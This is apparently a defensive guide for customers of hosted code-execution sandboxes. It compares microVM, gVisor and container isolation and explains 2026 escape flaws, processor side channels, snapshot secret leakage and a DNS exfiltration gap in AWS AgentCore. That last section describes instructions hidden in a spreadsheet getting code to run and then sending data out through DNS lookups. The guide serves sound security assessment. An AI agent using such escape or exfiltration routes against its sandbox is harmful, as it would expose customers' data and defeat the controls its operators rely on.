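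Firecracker comes with a companion program, the jailer, which AWS provides as a second barrier in case an attacker breaks out of the virtual machine. The jailer starts with administrator rights and prepares a folder with only the files this microVM needs. It makes that folder the only part of the file system that Firecracker can see and adds namespaces and control groups. It then switches to an unprivileged account and starts Firecracker, which installs its own seccomp filter.

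An attacker who takes over a jailed Firecracker process gains control of that one sandbox's memory and disk, much of which they already had. They can also make the 55 system calls that the filter permits, but they need another flaw, reachable through those calls, to take over the host. If the provider runs each microVM under a separate user account, the attacker can't open other microVMs' files or interfere with their processes.

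Providers can run Firecracker without the jailer, or use the jailer without changing the account Firecracker runs under. In the default installations that Andronchik and Lokhmakov examined, all three microVM products ran the VMM as root on the host with every capability. E2B's self-hosted version had Firecracker's filter on every thread, but microsandbox had no filter on any of its VMM's 16 threads. An attacker who took over microsandbox's VMM would therefore have controlled an unrestricted root process and, in practice, the host.

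According to the study, operators could add most of the missing restrictions by changing how the service starts. The researchers inferred this from the source code and did not test whether the products would still run with those changes. User namespaces are the most doubtful case, because they may take away the rights a VMM needs to use KVM. E2B's hosted service may well be stricter than the self-hosted version, but customers have to ask E2B to find out.

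### Firecracker, Cloud Hypervisor, libkrun and Kata

A provider that advertises microVMs may run them with any of several programs, which differ in how many features they expose to the guest and how much hardening the operator must do.

| Program | What it is | What it offers the guest | What a customer should ask about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firecracker | A VMM that AWS wrote for Lambda | Few devices and only plain disk images | The jailer, the account it uses and any optional features |
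| Cloud Hypervisor | A VMM for a wider range of cloud work | More devices, several disk formats and direct use of hardware such as graphics cards | Which devices and disk formats are switched on |
| libkrun | A library that other programs build in to start small virtual machines | A light virtual machine that suits desktop tools as well as servers | Every restriction around the VMM, because libkrun adds none itself |
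| Kata Containers | A container runtime that starts a virtual machine for each group of containers | Ordinary container images, inside a virtual machine | Which VMM it uses, and how the guest gets its files |

All three VMMs are written in Rust, which prevents many memory errors but not all. Firecracker is still small, though it has grown. Agache and colleagues put it at roughly 50,000 lines in 2020, and Andronchik and Lokhmakov counted about 85,000 in 2026. The two teams may have counted differently, but new features account for at least some of the increase, and one of those features introduced a serious flaw.

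Kata can start its virtual machines with Firecracker, Cloud Hypervisor or QEMU, so a customer can't infer the size of the VMM from the name "Kata". It also runs a helper program inside the guest to manage the containers. Many installations share the container's files with the guest through another helper on the host, which hostile code in the guest can also attack. A customer told only "we use Kata" knows that each group of containers has its own kernel, which is a big improvement on a shared one.

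### Bare metal, or one virtual machine inside another

Some providers run microVMs on bare metal, physical machines with no other hypervisor underneath. Vercel Sandbox uses bare-metal machines from AWS's EC2 service, according to Cybernews. On such machines, the provider's own kernel controls the processor's virtualization features directly, and an attacker who escapes from a microVM has reached the physical machine.

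Other providers rent ordinary virtual machines and start microVMs inside them, which is called nested virtualization. The cloud company's hypervisor has to handle many operations, which can slow down work that uses the disk or network heavily. But an attacker who escapes from a microVM reaches only the rented virtual machine, and would still have to get past the cloud company's hypervisor to reach the hardware.

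The outer barrier around a rented virtual machine mainly protects the cloud company's other customers. Inside that machine, the sandbox provider may run dozens of microVMs for different customers, and an escape from one endangers all of them. A customer should therefore ask whether the provider ever puts two customers on the same rented machine.

A provider may also use nested virtualization to let customers start virtual machines inside their sandboxes, which is useful for testing phone apps or other operating systems. The guest can then use parts of the host's KVM that an ordinary guest never reaches.

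### Two flaws in VMMs

**CVE-2026-5747** was in Firecracker's code for PCI, one of two ways a guest can communicate with its virtual devices. A guest could change a queue's settings once the device was in use, making Firecracker write outside the memory it had reserved. AWS's *CVE-2026-5747* (2026) says an attacker with root in the guest could crash Firecracker or possibly run code on the host. Running code required further conditions, such as a custom guest kernel or particular snapshot settings.

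The flaw affected versions 1.13.0 to 1.14.3 and version 1.15.0, and only when the operator had enabled PCI. The older method, which is the default, was not affected. AWS released the fix in versions 1.14.4 and 1.15.1 on 7 April 2026 and said that none of its services was affected. E2B's self-hosted version used Firecracker 1.14.1 at the time, so it was at risk only if it also started Firecracker with PCI.

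PCI can make disks and networks faster, so a provider has a good reason to use it. A customer can often tell from inside the guest whether PCI is on, because a Firecracker guest without it normally has no entries in /sys/bus/pci/devices.

**CVE-2026-45782** was a flaw in the part of Cloud Hypervisor that emulates disks. Cloud Hypervisor can start a disk operation and do other work until the operation finishes. The flaw made it use memory it had already released, which is called a use-after-free. According to Andronchik and Lokhmakov, the official advisory warned that an attacker in the guest could turn this into a full escape. They class it as a potential escape because nobody had published a complete attack.

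Cloud Hypervisor was vulnerable in its default settings, so this flaw was the more worrying of the two, even though their scores were almost the same (8.9 and 8.7). A researcher from Qubes OS, an operating system built around virtual machines, reported it. The developers fixed it in versions 51.2 and 52.0, released on 14 May 2026. Arrakis was still installing version 44.0, from early 2025.

Either flaw would first have given an attacker control of the VMM. Any further access would have depended on the account, folder and filter used to confine the VMM process, so the same flaw can be contained at one provider and give an attacker control of the host at another.

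### A flaw in the jailer itself

**CVE-2026-1386** was a flaw in the jailer, the program that is supposed to contain such an attack. The jailer prepares its folder with administrator rights, and under some conditions it followed a link in that folder to a file elsewhere on the host. According to AWS's *CVE-2026-1386* (2026), a user could exploit this to overwrite any file on the host. The flaw affected Firecracker 1.13.1 and earlier, as well as 1.14.0. AWS announced the fixed versions, 1.13.2 and 1.14.1, on 23 January 2026.

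The attacker needed access to the jailer's folder on the host, which code inside a microVM doesn't normally have. AWS said its own services were safe because they restrict access to the host and to that folder, and it advised operators who couldn't update to do the same. The flaw was therefore most dangerous where other, less trusted programs or staff accounts shared the host with Firecracker. As with the runc flaws of 2025, a program with full rights handled files that somebody else might have prepared.

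### PwnEscape: a flaw in the host's network code

Technical details published in October placed PwnEscape (CVE-2026-99999) in the host's code for IPv4 network traffic, although early reports had described it as a flaw in KVM. Vercel's chief executive announced that his company had confirmed a "KVM zero day", meaning a flaw with no fix yet, and Cybernews repeated this before any technical details were public. Yibelo explains in *PwnEscape* that "KVM escape" describes the boundary his team crossed, not the code that failed.

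His team had set out to find this kind of flaw. Earlier research had concentrated on KVM itself, so they asked how much a guest could influence the rest of the host's kernel without attacking KVM, and they found an answer within three days.

A network packet carries a checksum, a number that lets the receiver detect damage. To save work, a guest can leave the checksum blank and specify where in the packet the host should write it. Linux checked the packet's header first and filled in the checksum later, without making sure that the specified position was beyond the header. A hostile guest could therefore change the header after Linux had approved it. The kernel then treated the header as longer than it was and copied neighbouring memory into the outgoing packet. iTnews quotes Yibelo as writing that "different parts of Linux were allowed to trust different versions of the same packet."

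Gerke reports in *Kritische Sicherheitslücke im Linux-Kernel* that the attack disclosed about 32 bytes of the host's memory per packet on Vercel's production service. Each leak is small, but Cybernews' *Critical Linux kernel vulnerability leads to full KVM escape* notes that an attacker could repeat it. This was already a breach of isolation, because the host's memory may hold other tenants' data or keys.

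According to Clubic's *Alerte maximale dans le cloud*, the researchers achieved the full takeover only on their own laboratory machines, and their tests also crashed a server along with its virtual machines. In the laboratory, they gained read and write access to the host's memory and used it to take control of the Firecracker process, which was running as root and without the jailer.

#### Would the jailer have stopped it?

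iTnews points out that production services are not meant to run Firecracker this way, and that the jailer limits what an attacker can do after taking over the process. This is a fair criticism of the demonstration, since code in a jailed process would not have had root's rights.

But the attacker in this case could write to the host's memory before controlling Firecracker, and might have used that access to change the kernel's records of what a process may do or to attack a different process. With the jailer in place, the researchers would have needed a different final step, and the published demonstration doesn't show whether one exists. Running the VMM as root is also less unusual than the criticism suggests, given what Andronchik and Lokhmakov found in all three default installations.

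Yibelo's company sells security tests and benefits from dramatic results. Customers don't have to rely on his word for the memory leak, because Vercel confirmed it on its own systems and Linux developers accepted a fix. The evidence for the takeover is mainly the team's own demonstration.

#### Who was affected

Any host could be vulnerable if it ran KVM guests and handled their packets in its own kernel. Replacing Firecracker with Cloud Hypervisor would not have helped, because the packets would still have reached the same network code.

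AWS said that EC2, Lambda and Fargate (its service for running containers) were not affected, but that statement covers only services whose hosts AWS manages. A sandbox company that rents a bare-metal EC2 machine installs its own Linux kernel and starts its own microVMs, and that kernel can be vulnerable even when EC2 is not. Vercel was in this position. A provider that says only "we run on AWS" has not shown whether its hosts are vulnerable to PwnEscape.

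Cybernews reports that the attacker needs no special privileges inside the guest, while Clubic says the attacker needs elevated ones. The Linux kernel's CVE team gave the flaw a severity score of 9.3, while Red Hat, Amazon and SUSE gave it 8.8 because they assumed that the attacker needs some privileges in the guest. The difference usually matters little for a hosted sandbox, since many services let the customer's code run as root in the guest.

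The mistake dates back to Linux 2.6.27, released in 2008. The fix entered the main kernel on 14 October 2026, and Gerke lists repaired releases in seven kernel series, from 5.10.272 in the oldest to 7.2.11 in the newest. The developer responsible described the change as an additional safeguard and planned a more thorough check of the information guests supply. A provider that patched in October should therefore expect to patch this code again. Clubic found no public evidence that anyone had used the flaw maliciously.

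### Flaws in KVM itself

Two other flaws of 2026 really were in KVM, and both depended on nested virtualization.

**Januscape (CVE-2026-53359)** was a flaw in KVM's older code for managing the second memory translation in software. Modern processors do most of this work, so ordinary guests rarely use that code. SC Media's *Linux bug dormant for 16 years can cause a VM escape* explains that it comes back into use when a guest runs its own virtual machine. The attacker needed root in the guest and access to nested virtualization, on either an Intel or an AMD processor. Root.cz's *Januscape* reports that Hyunwoo Kim, who found the flaw, says he could run code on the host with an unpublished attack. The code dated from 2010, and the fix entered the main version of Linux on 19 June 2026.

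**CVE-2026-99312** affected only AMD hosts. KVM kept using a nested guest's memory table after releasing the table, which let an attacker with root in the outer guest read and change the host's memory. *CVE-2026-99312 KVM Escape & NoisyTCP CVE-2026-99288*, an article on TecAdmin, a how-to site for administrators, reports that researchers read about 127 GB from a DigitalOcean host and made one small, controlled change. Fixed kernels (7.3.5, 6.18.64 and 6.12.118) came out on 17 November 2026. A week later, Debian 13 had the fix, but Debian 12 and the affected versions of Ubuntu did not.

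Root.cz's *Chyba v KVM na procesorech AMD* recommends that operators switch off nested virtualization until a fixed kernel is available. Most sandboxes can do without it, because the code they run, such as a script that analyses a spreadsheet, doesn't need to start a virtual machine.

Arrakis is an example of how a default setting can create the exposure. The installation that Andronchik and Lokhmakov tested had nested virtualization on, ran the sandbox's work as root and used a server with an AMD processor. It appears to have met the conditions for both flaws months before anyone published them.

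The same flaws weaken the outer barrier at providers that run microVMs inside rented virtual machines. An attacker who escaped from a microVM could gain root in the rented machine, which has nested virtualization switched on, and could then try Januscape or CVE-2026-99312 against the cloud company's host if that host was still unpatched.

### Comparing the families

Andronchik and Lokhmakov's figures are the only ones here that cover microVMs, gVisor and containers on one server. The first column of numbers shows how many different kinds of system call each program made to the host while a Python script loaded two numerical libraries. The second shows how many published flaws led, or might have led, to an escape in the two years to 20 May 2026.

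| Isolation program | Different host system calls | Escape-class CVEs | What the CVE figure contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud Hypervisor | 8 | 1 | CVE-2026-45782, a potential escape in the default settings |
| Firecracker | 13 | 2 | One flaw in an optional feature and one in the jailer |
| libkrun | 25 | 0 | No published CVEs of any kind |
| gVisor | 41 | 0 | Three CVEs, none of them an escape |
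| runc | 62 | 4 | The three flaws of November 2025 and a more limited one |

The system calls made to the host closely match each design. A VMM needs only a few kinds of call to keep a guest running, gVisor needs more because it does a kernel's work, and a container passes nearly all its calls to the host kernel. This supports the claim that a microVM exposes fewer host functions.

The column counts kinds of system call but doesn't measure how much kernel code each one runs, so it shouldn't be read as a safety score. Firecracker, for example, sends a packet with a single call, which reaches the network code that PwnEscape exploited. The count also excludes work that KVM does for the guest. Cloud Hypervisor's low figure may partly reflect its use of io_uring, which can carry out many different disk operations through very few kinds of call.

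**libkrun's security is unmeasured despite its count of zero reported flaws**, since few people seem to have searched its roughly 72,000 lines of code. The project was less than six years old at the time of the study, and the researchers knew of no academic study of it. It had about 2,100 GitHub stars, a rough sign of public interest, compared with 34,200 for Firecracker.

The other CVE counts also need careful reading. Firecracker had two escape-class flaws and Cloud Hypervisor had one, but Cloud Hypervisor's was the most serious that year because it worked against the default settings. Firecracker's first flaw needed an optional feature and further conditions, and its second needed access to the host's files. Each program had only two CVEs of any kind in the period, which is far too few to rank them.

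The period also ended before PwnEscape, Januscape and CVE-2026-99312 became public. Repeating the count today would not add them to any row, because the study assigns such flaws to the Linux kernel, on which every program in the table depends. The researchers argued in May that a flaw in the host's kernel leads to an escape from a microVM only if the VMM also has a flaw. PwnEscape disproved this by reaching the host through Firecracker's normal handling of packets.

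The table leaves out the study's score for 14 kernel features. The study presents the score as a measure of what an attacker can reach on the host, but its tests ran inside the guest, where a microVM's own kernel handles most of them.

### What to require from a microVM provider

The settings below would have affected a provider's exposure to the flaws above more than the type of isolation would. The type of isolation alone would not have been enough to determine exposure to any of them. Some entries are inferred from how the flaws work.

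| Setting | Effect on the flaws of 2026 | Can the customer check it? |
|---|---|---|
| VMM runs under its own unprivileged account, in a restricted folder and with a filter on every thread | Limits the damage from flaws in the VMM; makes PwnEscape harder to turn into a full takeover but doesn't stop the memory leak | No, only the provider can |
| Nested virtualization is off for sandboxes | Blocks Januscape and CVE-2026-99312 from inside a sandbox | Largely. The device /dev/kvm should be missing, and the processor's list of features should not include "vmx" or "svm" |
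| Customer's code runs without root in the guest | Adds a step to most of these attacks, because the attacker first has to gain root in the guest | Yes, and the customer can often choose it |
| Optional devices and transports are off unless needed | Avoids CVE-2026-5747 | Partly, from the devices visible in the guest |
| Nobody else can write to the jailer's folder on the host | Avoids the conditions for CVE-2026-1386 | No |
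| Host runs a kernel with the October and November 2026 fixes | Removes PwnEscape and, on AMD hosts, CVE-2026-99312 | No, the guest shows only its own kernel |

The guest's kernel is also worth checking, even though a customer has to assume that an attacker can take it over. If the code starts without root, an attacker may need to exploit a flaw in that kernel before trying to attack the host. A provider can make this harder by keeping the kernel up to date and leaving out unused features, as E2B does.

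At the "low" level, any of these programs offers more isolation than the task requires, so the customer can choose based on price and convenience. At the "elevated" level, a microVM provides the required barrier between the guest and the host's kernel. The customer should still confirm that the VMM doesn't run as unrestricted root, because otherwise one flaw in the VMM is enough to give an attacker control of the host.

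At the "hostile" level, the customer should ask for every setting in the table and the date the provider installed each kernel fix. It should also ask what the provider would do during the days or weeks when an escape is public and no fixed kernel exists, as happened to some Linux distributions with PwnEscape. The most sensitive work could be moved to reserved machines or paused during that time, so the customer should decide beforehand which jobs can wait.

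## Checking what leaks between customers through shared hardware and snapshots

PwnEscape and the KVM flaws let an attacker do something the host's software should have refused. One customer can also learn another's secrets even when every access rule works correctly, because sandboxes on the same machine share a processor and sometimes start from the same saved memory.

### How a processor gives data away

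Main memory is slow compared with a processor, so the processor keeps recently used data in caches, which are small and much faster. Any program can time its own reads, and a quick read means the data was already in the cache. If two tenants share a cache, one can use these timings to work out which parts of it the other has just used. Some encryption code reads different places in memory depending on the key, and for such code the timings are enough to recover the key.

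Speculative execution makes the problem worse. *Spectre Attacks* (Kocher, Genkin and colleagues, 2018) explains that when a program's next step depends on a value that hasn't arrived from memory, the processor guesses and carries on. If the guess was wrong, the processor discards the results, but the data it fetched in the meantime stays in the cache. An attacker who can influence the guesses can make a victim's program fetch a secret it would not normally read, then recover it by timing cache accesses.

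Suppose the secret is a database password in another customer's sandbox on the same machine. The attacker's program never receives the password from the processor, and the logs contain no refused request.

Related attacks, called microarchitectural data sampling (MDS), read data left in small buffers inside a processor core. Manufacturers have corrected many of these weaknesses in newer processors. For older ones, they release microcode, which is updatable firmware inside the processor. The host's kernel must then clear the caches, buffers or predictions whenever a core switches between parties that don't trust each other. Clearing takes time, so operators have a reason to clear as little as they safely can.

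### The 2023 study of Firecracker

AWS designed Firecracker to protect tenants from hidden channels of this kind as well as from escapes. In *Microarchitectural Security of AWS Firecracker VMM for Serverless Cloud Platforms* (2023), Weissman, Tiemann and colleagues tested how well it does this on a server with an Intel Skylake processor. They ran published attack programs directly on the server and then inside Firecracker microVMs, with different protections switched on.

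One variant of the Medusa attack leaked data between two microVMs but not between two ordinary processes on the same server. The researchers suspect the difference comes from how virtual machines translate memory addresses. Neither disabling simultaneous multithreading, which lets one core run two programs at once, nor enabling MDS protection in the guest's kernel stopped the leak. Enabling that protection in the host's kernel did stop it. AWS's setup guide for operators didn't mention the host setting, although most Linux distributions enable it by default.

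Some Spectre variants also leaked data with all of AWS's recommended protections in place, and a few still worked without multithreading if attacker and victim took turns on one core. Firecracker 1.0.0 and 1.4.0 gave the same results, as expected, since the protections are in the processor's microcode and the host and guest kernels, and Firecracker adds none of its own.

AWS told the researchers that its services had additional protections and were not affected. It agreed that Firecracker needs microcode updates and secure host and guest systems, and planned to update its guide. The tests used one older processor and sample victim programs, so they showed that the channels existed but not that anyone could steal a real customer's key through them. They still matter to customers because they show that a provider can't answer a question about side channels just by saying "we use Firecracker".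 According to Firecracker's README, safe sharing depends on "a well configured Linux host operating system".

### VMScape and L1TF Reloaded

Two attacks published in 2025 recovered real secrets. Researchers at ETH Zurich found that a guest could influence the processor's branch predictions while the host was running the guest's VMM. Their attack, VMScape (CVE-2025-40300), read memory from QEMU, a VMM, at 32 bytes a second on an AMD Zen 4 processor. SecurityWeek reports that it found and extracted a disk-encryption key in about 18 minutes.

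The danger to other customers is smaller than one might infer from those figures, because each virtual machine normally has its own VMM process and the attacker reads only the one serving their own sandbox. That process may still hold provider secrets, such as a storage key, so a customer can ask the provider which secrets it keeps there. The published attack was against QEMU, but Firecracker also runs as an ordinary process on the host and needs the same protection.

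The paper's abstract, reproduced by Semiconductor Engineering, lists AMD's Zen 1 to Zen 5 processors and Intel's Coffee Lake. *VMSCAPE*, in the Linux kernel documentation, also lists Intel's Skylake, Cascade Lake, and Alder Lake and newer generations. Linux now clears the processor's predictions before the VMM runs if a guest has run since they were last cleared.

In one set of network tests by Gupta, a Linux developer who proposed a replacement with less overhead, this fix reduced throughput by up to 4.3% for guests with one virtual processor and by less than 1% for guests with four. Firecracker may slow down more, because it handles network requests in its own process and, according to NVD's *CVE-2025-40300 Detail*, the overhead should be highest where the processor switches often between guest and VMM.

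L1TF Reloaded is the more serious attack for tenants because it reads other customers' memory. L1TF, discovered in January 2018, is a flaw in Intel processors up to the Coffee Lake generation that lets a guest read data from a core's innermost cache. Cloud companies had blocked direct attacks between guests, but in *Rain*, Hertogh, Quakkelaar and colleagues combined L1TF with a weakness in KVM that developers had considered harmless by itself.

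With permission from both companies, the researchers rented machines from Google Cloud and AWS as ordinary customers, and reserved whole hosts so that no other customer's data was at risk. On Google's N1 machines, the attack recovered the private key of a web server in another virtual machine in 25 of 28 attempts, after 14.2 hours on average. It leaked about one byte a second, and many bytes were wrong at first. Heavy activity from other virtual machines made no significant difference. Neither company's monitoring detected anything over several months of work.

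On AWS's C5 machines, the same attack read some of the host's data but nothing from other guests. A Linux kernel normally maps all of the machine's memory, including the guests', but AWS removes the guests' memory from that mapping so the host cannot fetch it by mistake. Google later introduced a comparable protection and paid the researchers more than $150,000. Linux, AWS and Google have also removed the code that the attack used, but Google had searched KVM for such code in 2020 and missed it.

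As with PwnEscape, AWS's protection does not cover a sandbox company that runs its own Linux kernel on bare-metal machines rented from AWS. The attack succeeded on the researchers' own server, which ran ordinary Linux.

### Host settings to ask about

These settings matter whether the provider uses containers, gVisor or microVMs.

| Setting | What a good answer includes | Limits and cost |
|---|---|---|
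| Simultaneous multithreading (SMT) | It is off, or two customers never share a core at the same time | Switching it off can cost up to 30% of a processor's computing power; customers may still take turns on a core |
| Core scheduling | The host lets only one customer's sandboxes run on a core at any moment | It blocks direct attacks between guests but did not stop L1TF Reloaded |
| Microcode and kernel protections | The processor generation, the date of the last microcode update, and confirmation that no protection is switched off | Clearing caches and predictions slows some work |
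| Memory sharing between guests | The host does not merge identical memory from different customers | The provider needs more memory |
| Dedicated hosts | No other customer's code runs on the machine | Usually the most expensive choice |

The 30% figure comes from Weissman and colleagues, who assume that most providers of short-lived sandboxes keep SMT on unless they state otherwise, because switching it off means serving fewer customers on each machine. AWS switches SMT off for Lambda. Flatcar, a Linux distribution for running containers, leaves it on by default, although its maintainers say that software cannot fully fix L1TF or MDS on affected Intel processors while SMT is on.

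Core scheduling is a cheaper compromise. Microsoft's *About Hyper-V hypervisor scheduler type selection* warns that Hyper-V's older scheduler could expose guests to side-channel attacks when SMT was on. In the L1TF Reloaded attack, however, core scheduling placed the attacker's two virtual processors on one physical core, as the attack required. A provider with older Intel processors should therefore also say whether its hosts prevent the kernel from accessing guests' memory.

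A host can save space by merging identical memory from different guests, but a guest that writes to merged memory has to wait while the host makes a separate copy. This delay can reveal that another guest holds the same data. In its guide, AWS tells Firecracker operators to switch merging off.

Customers of container services can check some of this themselves in the folder `/sys/devices/system/cpu/vulnerabilities`, which lists known processor weaknesses and the protection in use. In an ordinary container, the folder normally shows the host's status. In a microVM it describes only the guest, so the customer has to ask the provider about the host.

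### Graphics cards

A graphics card is harder to divide safely than a processor. Providers usually connect one to a container with the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, which adds the card's device files and driver libraries as the container starts. The program's requests then go to NVIDIA's driver in the host's kernel, including under gVisor.

Passthrough gives a virtual machine a card to itself. The guest runs the card's driver, and a hardware unit called an IOMMU stops the card from reading or writing memory outside that guest. Cloud Hypervisor and QEMU support passthrough.

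Firecracker sandboxes usually offer no graphics card, because passthrough interferes with the memory overcommitment and snapshots that make microVMs cheap to run. Firecracker hosts normally allocate their guests more memory than the machine has, since few guests use their full share. With passthrough, the card can write to the guest's memory at any time, so the host has to reserve all of that memory from the start. A snapshot would also have to include the card's internal state, which is difficult to save and restore.

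The container arrangement adds to the attack surface, as **CVE-2025-23266** showed. The flaw was in the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, in a helper that runs as root on the host while a container starts. The helper accepted settings from the container's image that it should have ignored. An attacker who could get a provider to start a malicious image could gain root on the host, and with it access to every other container there. The security company Wiz found the flaw, which was rated 9.0 out of 10 for severity. It affected versions up to 1.17.7, and NVIDIA released the fix in version 1.17.8 in July 2025.

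As with the runc flaws of the same year, the risk was greatest at services that ran customers' own images and put several customers on one machine. A separate virtual machine for each customer would have contained the attack, but giving each container its own card would not have helped, because the attack reached the host before the customer's program started.

Cards also have their own memory, which can hold a model, its input and its answers. In January 2024, Trail of Bits described LeftoverLocals (CVE-2023-4969), a flaw that let one program read what another had left in a small, fast part of a card's memory. It affected some cards from AMD, Apple, Qualcomm and Imagination, but not the NVIDIA cards tested. A customer should ask whether two customers ever share a card at the same time, and how the provider clears or resets a card before the next customer gets it.

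### Two sandboxes from one snapshot

Providers use snapshots to avoid repeating slow preparation, such as loading libraries, for every new sandbox. Brooker (2022), writing about AWS Lambda, points out that sandboxes started from the same snapshot begin identical, down to the contents of the processor's registers, and that this similarity can cause problems.

Repeated random numbers are the main problem with starting several sandboxes from the same snapshot. A computer calculates random numbers from a hidden internal state, so two sandboxes with the same state will produce the same numbers. If a web application initialized its random number generator before the snapshot, two of its users could receive the same password-reset code. With some kinds of digital signature, anyone who sees the signatures of two different messages signed with the same random number can calculate the private key.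 These repeats can happen without an attacker causing them, even on a machine with no other customers.

When Firecracker restores a snapshot, it marks the guest as a copy by writing a new 16-byte identifier into the guest's memory and notifying the guest's kernel. The kernel uses the identifier to reseed its own random number generator. According to Firecracker's documentation, Linux has supported this since version 5.18 on machines that describe their hardware through ACPI, and since 6.10 on those that use the alternative standard, DeviceTree. *#snapsafety*, an AWS talk at FOSDEM 2024, calls the method "slightly racy", meaning that a program may request a random number just before the kernel reseeds.

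The larger gap is in ordinary programs, and it remains even after a provider restores the kernel's uniqueness. Firecracker's *Entropy for Clones* explains that some libraries keep their own random state, which the kernel cannot refresh. *Restoring Uniqueness in MicroVM Snapshots* (2021) proposed letting programs mark memory for the system to wipe when it suspends them, but each program would have to use this feature. *Random generator state cloning*, from the encryption library Mbed TLS, has separate instructions for applications that run on cloned systems.

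AWS leaves customers to keep their identifiers and secrets unique. Its *Working with snapshots* explains that every image for the Lambda MicroVMs service contains a Firecracker snapshot of the fully started application, including its running processes. AWS advises customers to create identifiers and secrets only after a microVM has started, and to use a cryptographic random generator that draws on the kernel's random numbers. Customers can use the `/run` hook to reset anything unique that already exists.

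A simple test is to start two sandboxes from one snapshot and have each print ten numbers from every random generator the application uses. If any generator produces the same list in both sandboxes, there is a fault. Different lists are encouraging, but the test may miss a fault that lasts only for the first moment after a restore.

### What to remove before saving a snapshot

A snapshot also copies whatever secrets were in the sandbox. Deleting a password file beforehand may not be enough, because a running program can still hold the password in memory and the deleted file's contents may remain on the disk. The safest method is to build the snapshot in a sandbox that has never held secrets or user files, and to add them after each copy starts.

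If the customer has to save a sandbox that has already done some work, it should go through the following:

- Passwords, access keys and tokens in files, environment variables and command histories. The customer should also replace them with new ones, since it can't be sure that it has found every copy.
- Private keys that the system or application created for itself, such as the key that identifies the machine to remote users.
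- Users' documents, browser sessions, temporary files, logs and the model's earlier conversations.
- Open network connections, which two copies may otherwise both try to continue.
- Machine names, identifiers and random state that have to differ between copies.

Pausing a sandbox saves its memory in the same way. E2B, for example, can keep paused sandboxes indefinitely, so a user's password may remain in the saved memory just as long. The customer should ask who can start a sandbox from a saved copy, whether the provider encrypts it, and whether deleting the original also deletes every copy made from it.

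### Deleted disks and memory

Linux fills memory with zeros before giving it to a new process, so a new microVM does not normally receive data left by an earlier one. The risk of a leak is greater if the provider reuses a running sandbox or VMM process to start sessions faster. If a customer asks about reuse, a good answer is that the provider ends the process after every session and never gives a used one to another customer.

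If the guest's disk is a new file on the host, its unwritten parts read as zeros. If the provider instead hands out sections of a physical disk, a new guest may be able to read the previous one's data unless something wipes or hides it. Many cloud services encrypt each disk with its own key and destroy the key on deletion, which makes every remaining copy unreadable at once. The customer should ask whether that key belongs to one sandbox, one customer or the whole service.

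Guest memory can also end up on the host's disk through swap, the disk space an operating system uses when it runs short of RAM. AWS's guide tells Firecracker operators to disable or secure swap. A provider's promise to delete your data when the session ends is therefore incomplete unless it also covers swap, snapshots, backups and logs.

### How much weight to give these leaks

No public figures show how often each kind of loss happens at hosted sandboxes, so any ranking is a judgement. A stolen credential is the most likely loss, since the attacker only has to find and use it. An escape needs a suitable flaw but can expose everything on the host. *From Hypervisor to Container* (2026), a survey of cloud security, calls escape the most severe threat on shared machines.

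Snapshot mistakes are probably the next most likely problem and may be more common than escapes, because the customer can cause them without an attacker. They are also the easiest to prevent, and they matter to every customer that builds its own snapshots, including one at the "low" level whose application creates passwords or keys.

Leaks through the processor are much less likely. VUSec, which developed the L1TF Reloaded attack, acknowledges that such attacks need rare expertise, leak data slowly and work only when the attacker and victim share a machine. Its attack on Google's machines took 14 hours on average, while an AgentCore session lasts at most eight hours. A sandbox that exists for five minutes to analyse one spreadsheet is a poor target. The expertise may become more common, since AI models have already found new flaws in virtualization software, but an attacker would still have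 to get onto the same machine as the target and stay there.

At the "elevated" level, up-to-date microcode and standard kernel protections are enough. A customer at the "hostile" level should also require that two customers never share a core at the same time. Dedicated hosts make sense for a customer whose sandboxes run for days with a secret whose loss would do serious damage, such as a key for signing software or moving money. Keeping the secret out of the sandbox is often cheaper.

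## Checking network access, credentials and the provider's management systems

Code that never escapes its microVM can still send out the customer's files and use any permissions the sandbox has. The best-documented example is AgentCore Code Interpreter, which AWS runs in Firecracker microVMs. Researchers used it to copy sample customer records out of a test account while the interpreter's network setting was "sandbox", without needing to attack the microVM.

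### What AgentCore's sandbox mode promised

AgentCore Code Interpreter has three network modes. Public mode gives code full internet access, and VPC mode connects it to a virtual private cloud, a private network that the customer sets up inside AWS. AWS originally advertised the third, Sandbox mode, as "complete isolation with no external access", according to BeyondTrust's *AWS Bedrock AgentCore Code Interpreter’s ‘Sandbox’ mode allows DNS queries* (2026).

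Phantom Labs, BeyondTrust's research team, found that code in sandbox mode could still look up outside domain names. Before a program connects to a website, it looks up the site's numerical address through the domain name system (DNS), and the query usually reaches a server that the domain's owner controls. The name in the query can contain data and the reply can contain instructions, so lookups alone allow slow two-way communication.

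The fault was in the network rules around the sandbox. An attacker first had to get code running in the interpreter, for example through instructions hidden in a spreadsheet or a malicious version of one of the more than 270 packages installed there. The attacker could then control the sandbox from outside and extract any data its AWS role could access. This affected customers who used sandbox mode, and what they could lose depended on the role. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research team, independently found the same fault.

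| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 September 2025 | Phantom Labs reports the open lookups to AWS |
| 1 November 2025 | AWS deploys a first fix |
| 17 November 2025 | AWS says it has withdrawn the fix "due to other factors"; Unit 42 sends its own report |
| 23 December 2025 | AWS decides to change its documentation instead |
| 16 March 2026 | BeyondTrust publishes its findings |
| 15 April 2026 | AWS closes the route |

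AWS said the behaviour was intended, because sandbox mode has to reach AWS's storage service, S3, and a program has to look up S3's address first. It recommended VPC mode to customers who needed complete isolation, and reworded the description of sandbox mode to "limited external network access". The flaw never received a CVE, although AWS rated its severity 7.5 out of 10.

This explanation is only partly convincing, because reaching S3 requires lookups of AWS's own names and not of every name on the internet. Sandbox mode now works that way. On 26 April 2026, Gebala (2026), in *AWS Bedrock AgentCore*, ran the same kinds of connection test in each mode:

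| Network mode | Outside names resolve? | Outside connections work? | AWS services |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Yes | Yes | Reachable |
| Sandbox | No | No | Only S3 accepts connections |
| VPC without a DNS filter | Yes | No | Reachable through private connections the customer sets up |
| VPC with a DNS filter | No | No | As above |

These are one practitioner's results from one AWS region, and Gebala did not try to send data out through the DNS lookups. They still show that, unless the customer adds a filter called Route 53 Resolver DNS Firewall, VPC mode has the same gap that AWS closed in sandbox mode. AWS had recommended VPC mode as the safer choice. Its compliance check, *bedrockagentcore-codeinterpreter-networkmode-check*, marks public and sandbox modes as non-compliant, but an interpreter in VPC mode would pass with or without the filter.

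By May 2026, AWS's *Resource management* said sandbox mode gives limited access to AWS services and named only S3, which fits Gebala's results. Articles from March and the Q&A at the end of BeyondTrust's updated report still describe the gap as open, so customers should test their own interpreter.

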